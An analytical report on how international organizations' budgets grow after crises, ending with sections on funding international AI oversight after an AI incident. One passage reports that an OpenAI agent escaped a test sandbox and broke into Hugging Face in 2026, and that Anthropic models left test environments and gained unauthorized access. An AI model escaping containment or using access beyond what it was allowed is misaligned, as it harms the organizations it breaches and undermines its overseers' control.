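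The quota increase would shrink the NAB again and replace the remaining bilateral loans, leaving the IMF's overall lending capacity unchanged. That capacity was SDR 695 billion, or $932 billion, in December 2023. The IMF counts SDR 982 billion in total resources, but it can't lend the money of members whose own economies are weak, and it holds some back as a precaution.

Each government still has to consent individually, often after a vote in its legislature. The increase needs the consent of members with 85% of quotas. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2025). The United States, with 17.42%, had not. Even if every other member had consented, the total would have been below 83%.

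The Executive Board has repeatedly extended the deadline by six months, most recently in May 2026, to 15 November 2026, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026). The managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, said in April that she was optimistic about getting congressional approval that year. In mid-October, 34 months after the governors' vote, Bessent was still working to secure it.

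The Trump administration supports the increase and included it in its budget request to Congress for the 2026 financial year. The Bretton Woods Committee's *Understanding IMF Quota Reform* explains that the American commitment to the NAB would fall correspondingly and that voting shares would stay the same, because every quota rises by the same percentage. This delay therefore can't be due to a shift of votes to China, which might partly explain the previous one. A simpler reason is that Congress has little cause to hurry, since Bessent himself says the IMF has sufficient resources.

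The temporary loans have made it easier for the IMF to wait for the quota increase. By October 2025, 36 of the 42 bilateral lenders had extended their agreements. Without the other six, the IMF's lending capacity was only about 2% lower. Voluntary funding had a similar effect on ICAO's security audits.

Of the 36 extended bilateral loan agreements, 29 expire at the end of 2027 if the quota increase has not taken effect by then. The IMF would then have to ask those lenders for another extension to keep covering the gap. Georgieva also argues that quotas would give the Fund "scary" firepower, because more of its money would be immediately available in a crisis. The argument is reasonable, though the Fund managed without the larger quotas from 2011 to 2016.

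### What a spending agency could copy

A central bank can lend the IMF $10 billion from its reserves and still count the money as its own, because the IMF has borrowers who repay it. An agency that spends its money on inspectors has no such borrowers, so a central bank that gave it $10 million could no longer count that money among its reserves.

A credit line could still help such an agency start sooner. Suppose an agency with an annual budget of $100 million has a $10 million credit line for emergencies. After a shock, it borrows the full amount and sends out inspectors within days, without waiting for a budget vote or a donors' conference. It then has to repay the $10 million, plus any interest, from new dues or gifts. If members provide neither, it must cut a tenth of a year's budget to clear the debt. A full contingency fund would let the agency respond as quickly without leaving it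 in debt.

The IMF's practice of agreeing terms before a crisis is easier for other organizations to copy. The IMF already had the New Arrangements to Borrow (NAB) in 2008, so it could enlarge them rather than create a new arrangement. A spending agency could keep a standard trust-fund agreement ready, along with a list of governments that have agreed in principle to use it. This would save some weeks of drafting, although legislatures might still have to approve the money.

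The history of the quotas also gives members a reason to keep emergency funding separate from disputes over voting power. Japan asked for no change in voting power in return for its loan, and the first money was available within months. But some countries may refuse to contribute unless they get more voting power. China and the other large emerging economies might have lent less to the NAB if G20 governments had shown no willingness to reform the quotas.

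The United States has a veto at the IMF, so a delay in Congress holds up every other member's quota increase. The IAEA, however, can raise its budget with two-thirds of the votes, so no single legislature can stop it. A large contributor that objects can refuse to pay its share, as the United States has done at WHO, but the higher dues still apply to the other members.

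## What predicts the size, speed and permanence of an increase

Governments promised the IMF another $500 billion less than seven months after Lehman Brothers collapsed. WHO's members started owing higher dues four years after COVID-19 began, and the IAEA's members more than twelve years after the discoveries in Iraq. The table compares thirteen increases that followed eight shocks. "Unknown" means there is no comparable figure. Relative size is the increase as a share of the regular budget, except for WHO (base budget) and the IMF (lending resources or quotas).

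| Shock | Increase | Decision lag | Cash lag | Relative size | Assessed share | Survival after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl, 1986 | IAEA safety programme | 5 months | 8 months | 1.4% | 100% | Unknown |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | EBRD's Shelter Fund | 11 years | Unknown | New fund | 0% | Unknown |
| Iraq, 1991 | IAEA budget, mainly safeguards | 12 years | Over 12 years | 6.1%, later 10.2% | 100% | About 100% |
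| September 2001 | ICAO security plan | 5 months | Under 16 months | Unknown | 0% | About 85% |
| September 2001 | IAEA Nuclear Security Fund | 6 months | Unknown | About 5% | 0% | Unknown |
| Lehman, 2008 | IMF credit lines | Over 6 months | 10 months | 200% | Not applicable | About 100% |
| Lehman, 2008 | IMF quotas | 27 months | Over 7 years | 100% | Not applicable | Permanent |
| Fukushima, 2011 | IAEA regular budget | 6 months | Almost 10 months | 2.1% | 100% | Unknown |
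| Ghouta, 2013 | OPCW trust funds | Under 3 months | 3 months | 34% | 0% | About 22% |
| Ebola, 2014 | WHO contingency fund | About 1 year | Under 2 years | Under 1% | 0% | About 145% |
| Ebola, 2014 | World Bank pandemic insurance | About 2 years | Unknown | New fund | 0% | 0% |
| COVID-19, 2020 | Pandemic Fund | Over 2 years | Unknown | New fund | 0% | Too early |
| COVID-19, 2020 | WHO dues | 28 months | 4 years | About 4% | 100% | Too early |

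Some of the survival figures are rough. The ICAO figure compares donations in 2006 with those in 2002, and the OPCW figure uses an average for the decade after 2015. The WHO fund's figure of 145% compares 2020 with 2015, but by 2025 donors were giving less than in the fund's first year.

Governments made six of these decisions within seven months. In four of them, the money was voluntary or lent. The other two were increases in IAEA dues after the nuclear accidents, and neither added much more than 2% to the budget. The kind of money predicts speed better than anything about the shock. But governments choose the kind of money, often because they want to act quickly or keep control, so it isn't an independent cause.

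### Harm to rich states and news coverage

Harm to rich countries poorly predicts how fast a budget grows, though it may better predict which countries give. COVID-19 did far more damage in rich countries than the sarin attack at Ghouta, yet the OPCW received donations within three months, while WHO waited years for higher dues. Heerma van Voss and Lenz, in *Good Crises Wasted*, compared rich countries' payments to WHO from 1990 to 2020 with each country's deaths from severe epidemics. Badly hit countries soon gave much more earmarked money, but the increase faded after about two years.

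Public attention can matter separately from the damage. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. The US government's disaster office gave relief in 19% of them, and American network news covered about 10%. Worse disasters get more news and more relief, so simply comparing the two can't show whether one causes the other. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore measured competition for airtime, using the Olympic Games and the minutes that news programmes spent on their top three stories.

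A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to get relief. When the top three stories ran 2.4 minutes longer, the chance of coverage fell by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. Dividing the change in relief by the change in coverage (3 ÷ 4) gives a rough estimate that coverage raises the chance of relief by 75 points. The same calculation for the Olympics gives 120 points, which is impossible, so these estimates are imprecise. The estimate from the main model, which combines both measures, is about 68 points, with a standard error of 25.

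That effect applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news only when little else is happening. The average effect across all disasters is probably no more than 16 points, because many would receive relief or go without it regardless of news coverage.

The method is convincing, but it measures only whether one government gave any relief at all. Until 2002, declaring a disaster let the US ambassador spend up to $25,000, with more possible later. The study also leaves out wars and industrial accidents. It is better evidence about small initial aid than about budgets, particularly since 85% of the disasters that the networks reported received coverage on only one day.

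### Sponsors, organizations and costs

Most of the large increases had a powerful sponsor. The United States and Russia backed the destruction of Syria's chemical weapons, and the G20 backed the IMF loans. But somebody has to propose every increase, so it is easy to name a sponsor afterwards.

Changes within one organization are better evidence. The IAEA's Board agreed to a larger budget in 2003, after the United States stopped defending the budget ceiling and began lobbying for an increase. The crises over Iran and North Korea had also begun by then, so they may also have contributed. In 2009 the United States again wanted a much larger IAEA budget, but members settled on an increase of 2.7%. A large increase probably needs a sponsor, but having one is not enough.

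An existing organization with a plan can start sooner. ICAO copied its safety audits, and the IMF enlarged credit lines it already had. *COVID‐19 and Policy Responses by International Organizations* (Debre and Dijkstra, 2021) used the websites of 75 organizations to classify what they did about the pandemic from March to June 2020. Of these, 22 did nothing or only issued statements, 35 kept to their existing tasks and tools, and 18 took on new tasks or created new tools.

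Organizations with more staff were more likely to expand their work. Debre and Dijkstra estimate that an organization with ten times the staff was 1.6 times as likely to respond in some way. Budget size had no clear effect, though exact budgets were missing for 29 of the organizations.

Staff and plans do not guarantee a budget increase, however. The IAEA had both in 1997, when it warned that its resources were falling behind its workload, but its members did not raise its budget for another six years.

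A visible task with a clear end point helped the OPCW raise about a third of its annual budget for each of two years, though an end point also gives donors a natural time to stop giving. The Chernobyl shelter was at least as visible, but the G7 took eleven years to announce a fund for it.

Small requests also don't reliably succeed. The IAEA's members quickly agreed to small increases after both nuclear accidents, but donors have never given WHO's contingency fund its full $100 million in any year. The IMF quickly received by far the largest promises in the table. The cost to the giver probably matters more than the amount, since a central bank that lends to the IMF can still count the money as part of its reserves.

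### Rival powers and second shocks

Opposition from a great power matters most when the rules give it a veto. Without a veto, Russia could not stop the OPCW from funding investigations into who had used chemical weapons, and China could not stop WHO's second rise in dues. The United States held up the IMF's quota reform for five years because the reform could not take effect without US approval. Debre and Dijkstra found that organizations with both China and the United States as members were no less likely than others to expand during COVID-19. They acknowledge that joint membership is a crude measure of conflict, since two rivals can belong to an organization without fighting over it.

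Some of the larger increases in dues came after a second shock. WHO's members agreed to raise dues by 3% after Ebola and by 20% after COVID-19, and the IAEA's members raised its safeguards budget after the crises in Iran and North Korea. But the IAEA's budget rose by only 2.1% after Fukushima, which was also a second major nuclear accident.

Slow increases also leave more time for another shock to happen by chance. If relevant shocks occur at random, once every six years on average, the chance of at least one in any twelve years is about 86%. The shock before the IAEA's 2003 increase is therefore weak evidence by itself that the increase required a second shock.

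### Why new powers can come without money

Much of the research on crises is about the authority of international organizations rather than their funding. Kreuder-Sonnen's *International authority and the emergency problematique* (2019) examines how these organizations use emergencies to exceed their normal powers. Debre and Dijkstra cite Kreuder-Sonnen, along with Olsson and Verbeek, for the view that international organizations regularly benefit from crises.

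E-International Relations' *International Organizations’ Emergency Powers*, which summarizes Kreuder-Sonnen's book, argues that an organization's emergency powers last when supporters can persuade others that the powers are proportionate to the threat. WHO's members made many of its improvised powers permanent after the SARS epidemic of 2003, but restricted its authority after the later swine flu pandemic.

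The book makes a similar comparison between two powers of the UN Security Council. After September 2001 the Council began imposing permanent legal duties on all states, and it kept doing so. It also put terrorism suspects on sanctions lists without letting them appeal to a court, but later had to accept limits on that practice. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both powers, so their support can't explain the difference.

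The argument about proportionality, even if right, is little help in predicting budgets. WHO kept the powers it gained during SARS, but its members' dues stayed nearly flat. The IAEA approved wider inspection powers six years before it agreed to the larger budget. Governments can more easily accept a power that an organization may rarely use than higher dues every year.

### Crises that brought little money

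The table includes only cases where governments provided money, which creates selection bias. Suppose 30 of 40 crises had a powerful sponsor, and governments provided money after 10 of those 30 and none of the others. Only a third of the sponsored crises led to money, but sponsorship would look decisive in a table of the 10 funded crises because all of them had a sponsor.

Heerma van Voss and Lenz reduced this problem by following the budgets and staff of three organizations from their founding after the Second World War to 2020, including the years without a crisis. They found that core budgets grew more slowly after crises in health, finance and nuclear safety. The reduction was largest three to five years after a crisis, at one to two percentage points a year. If growth is 1.5 points lower for three years, the budget is about 4% smaller than it would have been, a shortfall larger than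 the increase the IAEA's members added after either nuclear accident.

This is the most relevant evidence on whether crises enlarge core budgets, and it suggests that they usually don't. But it covers only three organizations, and the data end before WHO's members agreed to the first 20% rise in dues.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a clearer example of a crisis that brought little. The treaty took effect in 1975 but did not create an organization like the IAEA or the OPCW. In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft agreement on checking compliance. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute, one of its reasons was that the agreement would not deal adequately with hostile states and terrorists.

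That autumn, someone mailed anthrax spores to American journalists and politicians. The treaty's members opened a review conference on 19 November, while Americans were still afraid of the letters, according to NTI, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The United States proposed ending the compliance talks, and the conference broke off on 7 December, according to Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End*. When members met again a year later, they agreed to hold annual meetings but did not take up verification, according to Boyd's (2002) *BWC Review Conference Meets, Avoids Verification Issues*.

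Members did not agree to create a support unit until December 2006, more than five years after the letters. It opened the following August with three professional staff, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007). The United Nations (2010) estimated its cost at only $614,200, before overheads. At 22%, the American share would be about $135,000.

The unit nearly closed in 2017 because members had not paid their dues, according to Arms Control Law's *CWC 20th anniversary* (2017).

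The Biological Weapons Convention's Implementation Support Unit grew little after COVID-19. In December 2022, almost three years after WHO declared the emergency, members added one full-time post to the unit, and only until 2027. They also considered using dues to fund the treaty's reserve for late payments, but kept contributions to it voluntary. Kazakhstan had proposed a working group to create an international agency for biological safety, but the decisions in the United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) do not include such a group.

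The treaty's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to *อนุสัญญาห้ามอาวุธชีวภาพ Biological Weapons Convention*, a brochure with information from September 2024. The 2010 estimate was $2.01 million, so the budget has probably lost about a quarter of its value to inflation since then. Donors also pay for some projects. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, describes voluntary support for putting the treaty into practice, including in Africa.

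Neither shock is a perfect test. The FBI eventually concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory had sent the anthrax letters, and international inspections might not have stopped that person. COVID-19 was a public health emergency, so governments had good reason to fund health organizations instead. But the treaty also had no established organization to build on, and its members decide by consensus.

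The consensus rule still disrupts meetings. *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (CBW Events, 2025) reports that Russia's procedural objections ended the 2025 annual meeting on the day it opened. Russia had raised the same objections in the two previous years. The same report says members had not properly discussed financial matters at these meetings since the 2022 conference.

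The OSCE was an established organization, but its members still could not agree on a budget during a major war. Debre and Dijkstra count it among the organizations that expanded during COVID-19, because it began providing humanitarian aid. Yet its members, which include both Russia and Ukraine, were already deadlocked over the budget before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, and they did not end the deadlock until four years after it.

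### How far these cases support a forecast

Thirteen increases are too few to separate the effects of seven possible predictors. Even if each predictor is only a yes or no, there are 128 combinations. The cases are also not independent, because four of the increases were at the IAEA and the United States was an important donor, sponsor or opponent in most of the thirteen.

Seven of the eight shocks in the table involved organizations funded by dues, and in none of those seven did members agree within a year to raise the regular budget by much more than 2% in real terms. Even if these were a random sample of independent shocks, exceptions could still occur in up to 35% of future cases, at the 95% confidence level (1 − 0.05^(1/7)). They are not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is greater. IAEA members did raise dues outside the normal calendar, at a special session on inflation, but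 that increase only helped the budget keep up with prices.

The first substantial money after a shock will therefore probably be voluntary or borrowed, and a large permanent increase in dues will probably take years, if it comes at all. The cases are much less useful for predicting how much money will come or how long it will last. Survival ranges from zero to about 145% among the voluntary funds alone, and six of the thirteen increases have no usable figure.

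The Biological Weapons Convention will soon provide a small test. A working group created by its members in 2022 is due to hold its last scheduled session on 7–11 December 2026, according to UNODA. It is negotiating one mechanism to help members apply the treaty and another to review scientific developments. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that most of the text was settled by August but that a trust fund for assistance was still under discussion. Judging by past cases, that voluntary fund is more likely than a large increase in dues, though any single member can still block both.

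## Whether an AI incident could bring comparable money

No international organization inspects AI companies or responds to AI emergencies. If an AI system caused serious harm tomorrow, governments that wanted to pay for an international response would first have to decide where to send the money. The existing international bodies on AI write reports, hold meetings and compare testing methods, and they have very little money of their own.

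### Who could receive it

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and summarize existing research once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies and others. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) limits both to non-military AI. According to the UN's *FAQ*, neither can regulate or enforce anything. The Dialogue ends with a summary by its co-chairs, which carries less political weight because governments don't negotiate it, according to Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*.

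The resolution gave the two bodies no budget. It directed the Secretary-General to support them "within existing resources" and encouraged voluntary contributions from governments, companies and foundations. The UN's digital office coordinates the Panel's staff, some of whom come from UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* reports that governments had not wanted the digital office in charge, and that UN agencies are fighting over AI mandates as donations shrink.

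The UN Scientific Panel on AI appears to have no published budget. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not say how much each gave or on what conditions.

The closest available figures are for the Digital Cooperation Fund, a UN trust fund that is raising money for the Panel and the Dialogue. Donors paid it $5.47 million in 2024, according to UNDP's *Financial Reporting on Sources and Uses of Funds* (2025). Their payments fell 74% to $1.42 million in 2025, the year the General Assembly created the two bodies, according to UNDP's next accounts (2026). The fund also pays for work that has little to do with AI. The Digital Cooperation Fund's *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026) sets a 2026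 target of $4 million for a single project on public digital services, almost three times what donors paid into the whole fund in 2025.

The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1 billion to $3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help the countries with the least AI capacity obtain computing power, data and training. António Guterres promised to begin consultations on it soon, according to the United Nations, and UN News (2026) reported that he named a target of $3 billion in February 2026. That is about 350 times what the Digital Cooperation Fund has received since its launch in 2023. Even if donors provide the money, it would not pay for inspectors or an emergency team.

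The technical staff work in national institutes. Nine countries and the EU, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Kenya, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, 2026). China is not a member. The network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members later dropped "safety" from the name and made the United Kingdom the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network appears to have no joint budget, so governments would have to set up a shared account before they could pay into it.

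### What the alarms of 2026 produced

In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing software, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic later warned that its own models had also left test environments and gained unauthorized access to other organizations. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, reports both events. Governments and companies responded over the next five months:

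| Date in 2026 | Response | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Britain promises to seek a global AI agreement during its G20 presidency in 2027 | Plan for talks |
| Late September | The United States and China begin a dialogue on AI | Talks |
| 29 September | Companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | National, voluntary |
| 19 November | 26 members of the US House of Representatives form an AI safety caucus | National |
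| 30 November | Britain proposes a "Manchester Compact" | Plan for international principles |
| 3 December | The White House says six companies will hire outside auditors by the end of the year | National, voluntary |

None of these responses seems to have brought new money to an international organization. The accord comes closest to funding oversight, but the money would come from the companies. The six companies, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, also agreed to form internal safety teams (Reuters 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

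The British plan is more international. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out the principle that humans must always keep control of AI. The proposed international compact would also cover independent checks and the disclosure of incidents. The British government wants the compact agreed before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If governments agree on independent checks, somebody will have to pay for them, but negotiations have barely begun.

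It is hard to tell how much the incidents contributed to these measures. The founders of the House caucus cited the Hugging Face breach. But *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Prime Minister Burnham had announced his G20 plan in September. Two months later, he told a parliamentary committee there was evidence that AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the previous week (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). That attack may have made the plan more urgent, but it can't have prompted it.

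The lack of money so far is only weak evidence about whether a disaster would bring any. The July breach killed nobody, and the American authorities could deal with the company responsible. Five months is also too short for most increases in dues, though it is long enough for voluntary contributions, as the OPCW's work in Syria showed.

### Three shocks on the same date

Suppose that governments have already created an AI inspection agency with a regular budget of $100 million a year. On 1 March 2027 it faces one of three shocks:

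- A cyberattack run by AI agents disables hospitals and banks in several countries.
- Inspectors discover that a government has secretly trained an AI system that an agreement prohibits.
- An AI system helps someone cause an event that kills hundreds of people.

The table starts from that date, adds the lags from the most similar past cases, and applies those cases' growth rates to the $100 million. It does not account for the agency's budget calendar, which could move the dates by a year or more.

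| Shock | Past case | Decision | First money | Added per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | IAEA dues after Chernobyl | August 2027 | November 2027 | $1.4 million |
| Cyberattack | IAEA Nuclear Security Fund after September 2001 | September 2027 | Unknown | $5 million |
| Breach | Voluntary money for safeguards after Iraq | No single decision | 2028 | $3.7 million, reaching $27 million in 2033 |
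| Breach | IAEA dues after Iraq | 2039 | After March 2039 | $6.1 million, later $10.2 million |
| Mass deaths | WHO contingency fund after Ebola | About March 2028 | By March 2029 | Under $1 million |
| Mass deaths | WHO dues after COVID-19 | July 2029 | March 2031 | $4 million |
| Mass deaths | OPCW trust funds after Ghouta | By June 2027 | June 2027 | $34 million for two years |

The figures for voluntary safeguards money show its growth after 1991 relative to that year's regular safeguards budget of $57.1 million. The $27 million figure is a high estimate because it is based on 1997, an unusually good year for donations.

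In 2028, the first full year after the shock, the agency could therefore have between $0 and $34 million extra. The range is widest for the deadliest shock. After Ghouta, two great powers agreed on a specific job with an end point, while after Ebola governments were asked to fill a general reserve. If the $34 million then shrank as the OPCW's money did, the agency would be left with about $7.5 million a year.

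A breach is the least realistic of the three scenarios, because no binding agreement gives international inspectors access to AI companies. If a company broke the White House accord, the US government would have to deal with it. The Biological Weapons Convention also has no inspectorate, and it did not get one after the anthrax letters.

The assumption that a $100 million agency already exists also matters greatly. If donors increased their 2025 payments to the Digital Cooperation Fund by 34%, the fund would gain only about $480,000 a year. With such a small base, past payments into new funds are a better guide than percentage increases to what the existing AI bodies could receive. After the security shocks of 2001 and 2013, such payments ranged from roughly $4 million a year at first for ICAO's security plan to roughly $35 million for destroying Syria's chemical weapons. The Pandemic Fund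 drew far larger pledges, but only after COVID-19 had killed millions of people, and most of its grants strengthen countries' own health systems.

### Whether a warning shot would release large sums

People who work on AI risk use the term "warning shot" for an incident that is bad enough to alarm governments but leaves them able to prevent something worse. The argument that a warning shot would lead governments to provide large sums starts with the low cost of international oversight. The OPCW plans to spend €82.9 million in 2026, and Guterres described even $3 billion as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue. An attack on hospitals and banks would also hurt the countries best able to pay and get plenty of news coverage. Politicians would already have plans available, such as the Manchester Compact.

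Low cost is the weakest part of this argument, because WHO's contingency fund is also cheap and donors have never filled it. Support from a powerful sponsor is more promising. The United States and Russia were rivals in Syria in 2013, yet both paid to destroy the country's chemical weapons. A frightening enough AI incident might produce a similar agreement.

Sceptics can reply that people may disagree about what happened. After an AI-assisted cyberattack, investigators have to establish who ordered it and how much difference the AI made. Burnham said only that AI had assisted the attack on the ministry, so people can argue that hackers could have done the same without it. A government that doesn't want to pay can put off its decision until the investigation ends.

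But governments can pay for some work without agreeing on who was to blame, as the United States and Russia did after Ghouta. After a cyberattack, donors could likewise pay to repair hospitals' computers and test other AI systems for the same weakness. Disagreement about blame is a much bigger obstacle to funding an investigation, as the OPCW found when it began naming perpetrators.

Secrecy is harder to get around. A government may not want to reveal which of its systems failed, or what its AI systems can do. The UN's AI bodies cannot take up military AI, so a state might share the details only with allies and spend the money on its own security services. ICAO's audits show that countries will let foreign experts see sensitive weaknesses if the reports stay confidential. But an airport's security plan is worth less to a rival than the code and trained parameters of a leading AI model, which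 a thief could copy and use.

The rivalry between the United States and China could also block a joint fund. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the two countries as moving further apart. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, says its AI centre will use the network of institutes to advocate for American interests as well as good measurement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's G20 plan needs the support of both countries.

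The US and China are at least discussing AI, which was a major topic during Xi Jinping's three-day visit to the White House in September, according to *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). A trust fund also doesn't need contributions from both countries. Their rivalry would do more damage to an increase in dues, since they owe 42% of the total under the UN scale. It would also limit what an agency could do with the money, because most leading AI developers are in one of the two countries.

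Governments may decide that AI companies should pay instead. The companies have the money and the technical knowledge, and the White House accord already makes them responsible for hiring auditors. After Fukushima, Japan and the plant's owner paid for the clean-up, so there was no international fund for it.

The Secretary-General's financing report suggests a way to combine the two approaches. Large technology platforms would voluntarily give the Global Fund for AI 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Raising $3 billion in a year would require $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. The report compares this with a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. That yearly amount would be more than enough for an inspection agency but far below the fund's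 target.

Company money has a drawback when the recipient is supposed to check the companies. During the negotiations on the Panel, governments broadly agreed that it had to be independent of large technology firms, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Four of its 40 members nevertheless have their main jobs at such firms in the United States. A compulsory fee that governments collect and an agency spends would be safer than a donation, because a company couldn't withdraw it after a critical report. Companies also have little reason to pay for helping countries without AI laboratories, so governments would still have to pay part of the cost.

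The most practical objection is that there is no AI inspectorate to fund. ICAO had a similar safety programme to copy after September 2001, but an AI agency would have to hire scarce, expensive staff, agree on what to test and get permission to enter companies.

Governments could speed this up by lending staff from their AI institutes, just as they lent security experts to ICAO, which helped it start cheaply and within 14 months. AI tests would probably cost more because they need computing power, and inspectors would depend on companies for access to unreleased models. Still, a small inspection team with borrowed staff is plausible within a year or two of an incident.

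An AI incident that caused limited physical damage might not bring an international AI body any money. If it did, the amount would probably be between $4 million and $35 million a year at first, as in 2001 and 2013. A catastrophe could bring hundreds of millions of dollars, but governments would probably spend far more on their own agencies. A larger international sum would be likely only if the US government wanted an international inspectorate, and in 2026 it responded by making agreements with companies.

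### The lags and the pace of AI

Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will surpass human experts. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its authors think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

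In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same month, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think people and organizations change slowly, and that this will determine how fast AI affects the world. They call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

If the AI Futures Project is right, AI may begin in 2027 to replace the researchers who develop it. A shock on 1 March would leave ten months until the end of that year. The cash lag is known for nine of the thirteen past increases, and only four of those lags were about ten months or less. Two of the four were IAEA increases of around 2% or less, and another was credit for the IMF. By the time higher dues arrived, the world might look very different from when members voted for them. The Independent International Scientific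 Panel on AI would also have time for only one more annual report, due for the Dialogue's meeting in May 2027. Its *Preliminary Report* warns that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act.

If Kapoor and colleagues are right, money that arrives slowly is worth much more. Hospitals and power companies will need years to adapt to AI, so an increase in dues that begins in 2031 could still pay for useful advice and training. But a criminal group may start using a new model long before a hospital has updated its defences, and the hospital's country would then need help within days. Both forecasts therefore support having some emergency money ready now.

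### What governments could arrange beforehand

An AI contingency fund would need a rule for releasing money. The World Bank's pandemic insurance required case counts and deaths in several countries before paying, which made it slow. A rule that required proof of who was responsible for an AI incident might never release anything. Members could let the fund spend $1 million when two national AI institutes agree that an incident has crossed a border, and require a vote for more. Ten false alarms would cost $10 million, so members might also want a yearly limit. Requiring two institutes to agree would make it harder for one government to use the fund for its own purposes. But the network's members are mostly allies, and China might not trust their judgment.

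The fund also needs money before the shock. The Secretary-General's report describes how donors raised money early for vaccines. Governments made legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank sold bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, got the money up front, which nearly doubled its funding in its first five years. The report suggests similar bonds for building AI capacity, but they could also pay for emergencies.

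Suppose ten governments each promise an agency $2 million a year for ten years, a total of $200 million. At an interest rate of 4%, bonds backed by those pledges could raise about $162 million immediately, before fees, while the governments would pay in only $20 million in the first year. The agency would receive no further income from the pledges, because every payment would go to the bondholders. Governments could sign the pledges now and sell the bonds only after a shock, which would avoid paying interest on the money before it is needed.

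The Digital Cooperation Fund could hold smaller standby contributions, since it already has a steering committee and agreements with donors. But its rules let organizations outside the UN join a project only with their own resources, so the fund could not pay a national AI institute to send its experts. The steering committee approved these rules recently and could presumably change them.

Tucker and colleagues recommend that donors to the Panel pool their money instead of earmarking it, so that no one can link a government's contribution to a particular finding. Pooled funding would also suit an emergency team that may have to investigate a donor country's companies.

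At the 2027 G20 meeting, Britain could ask members for standby contributions along with their support for the Manchester Compact. The UN General Assembly will review its 2024 agreement on digital technology the same year, and may decide then whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. It could also give one of them an emergency role and a budget. But the UN has been cutting its regular budget, and Tech Policy Press' *UN Reaches Consensus on AI* already lists budget constraints among the obstacles to funding both bodies.
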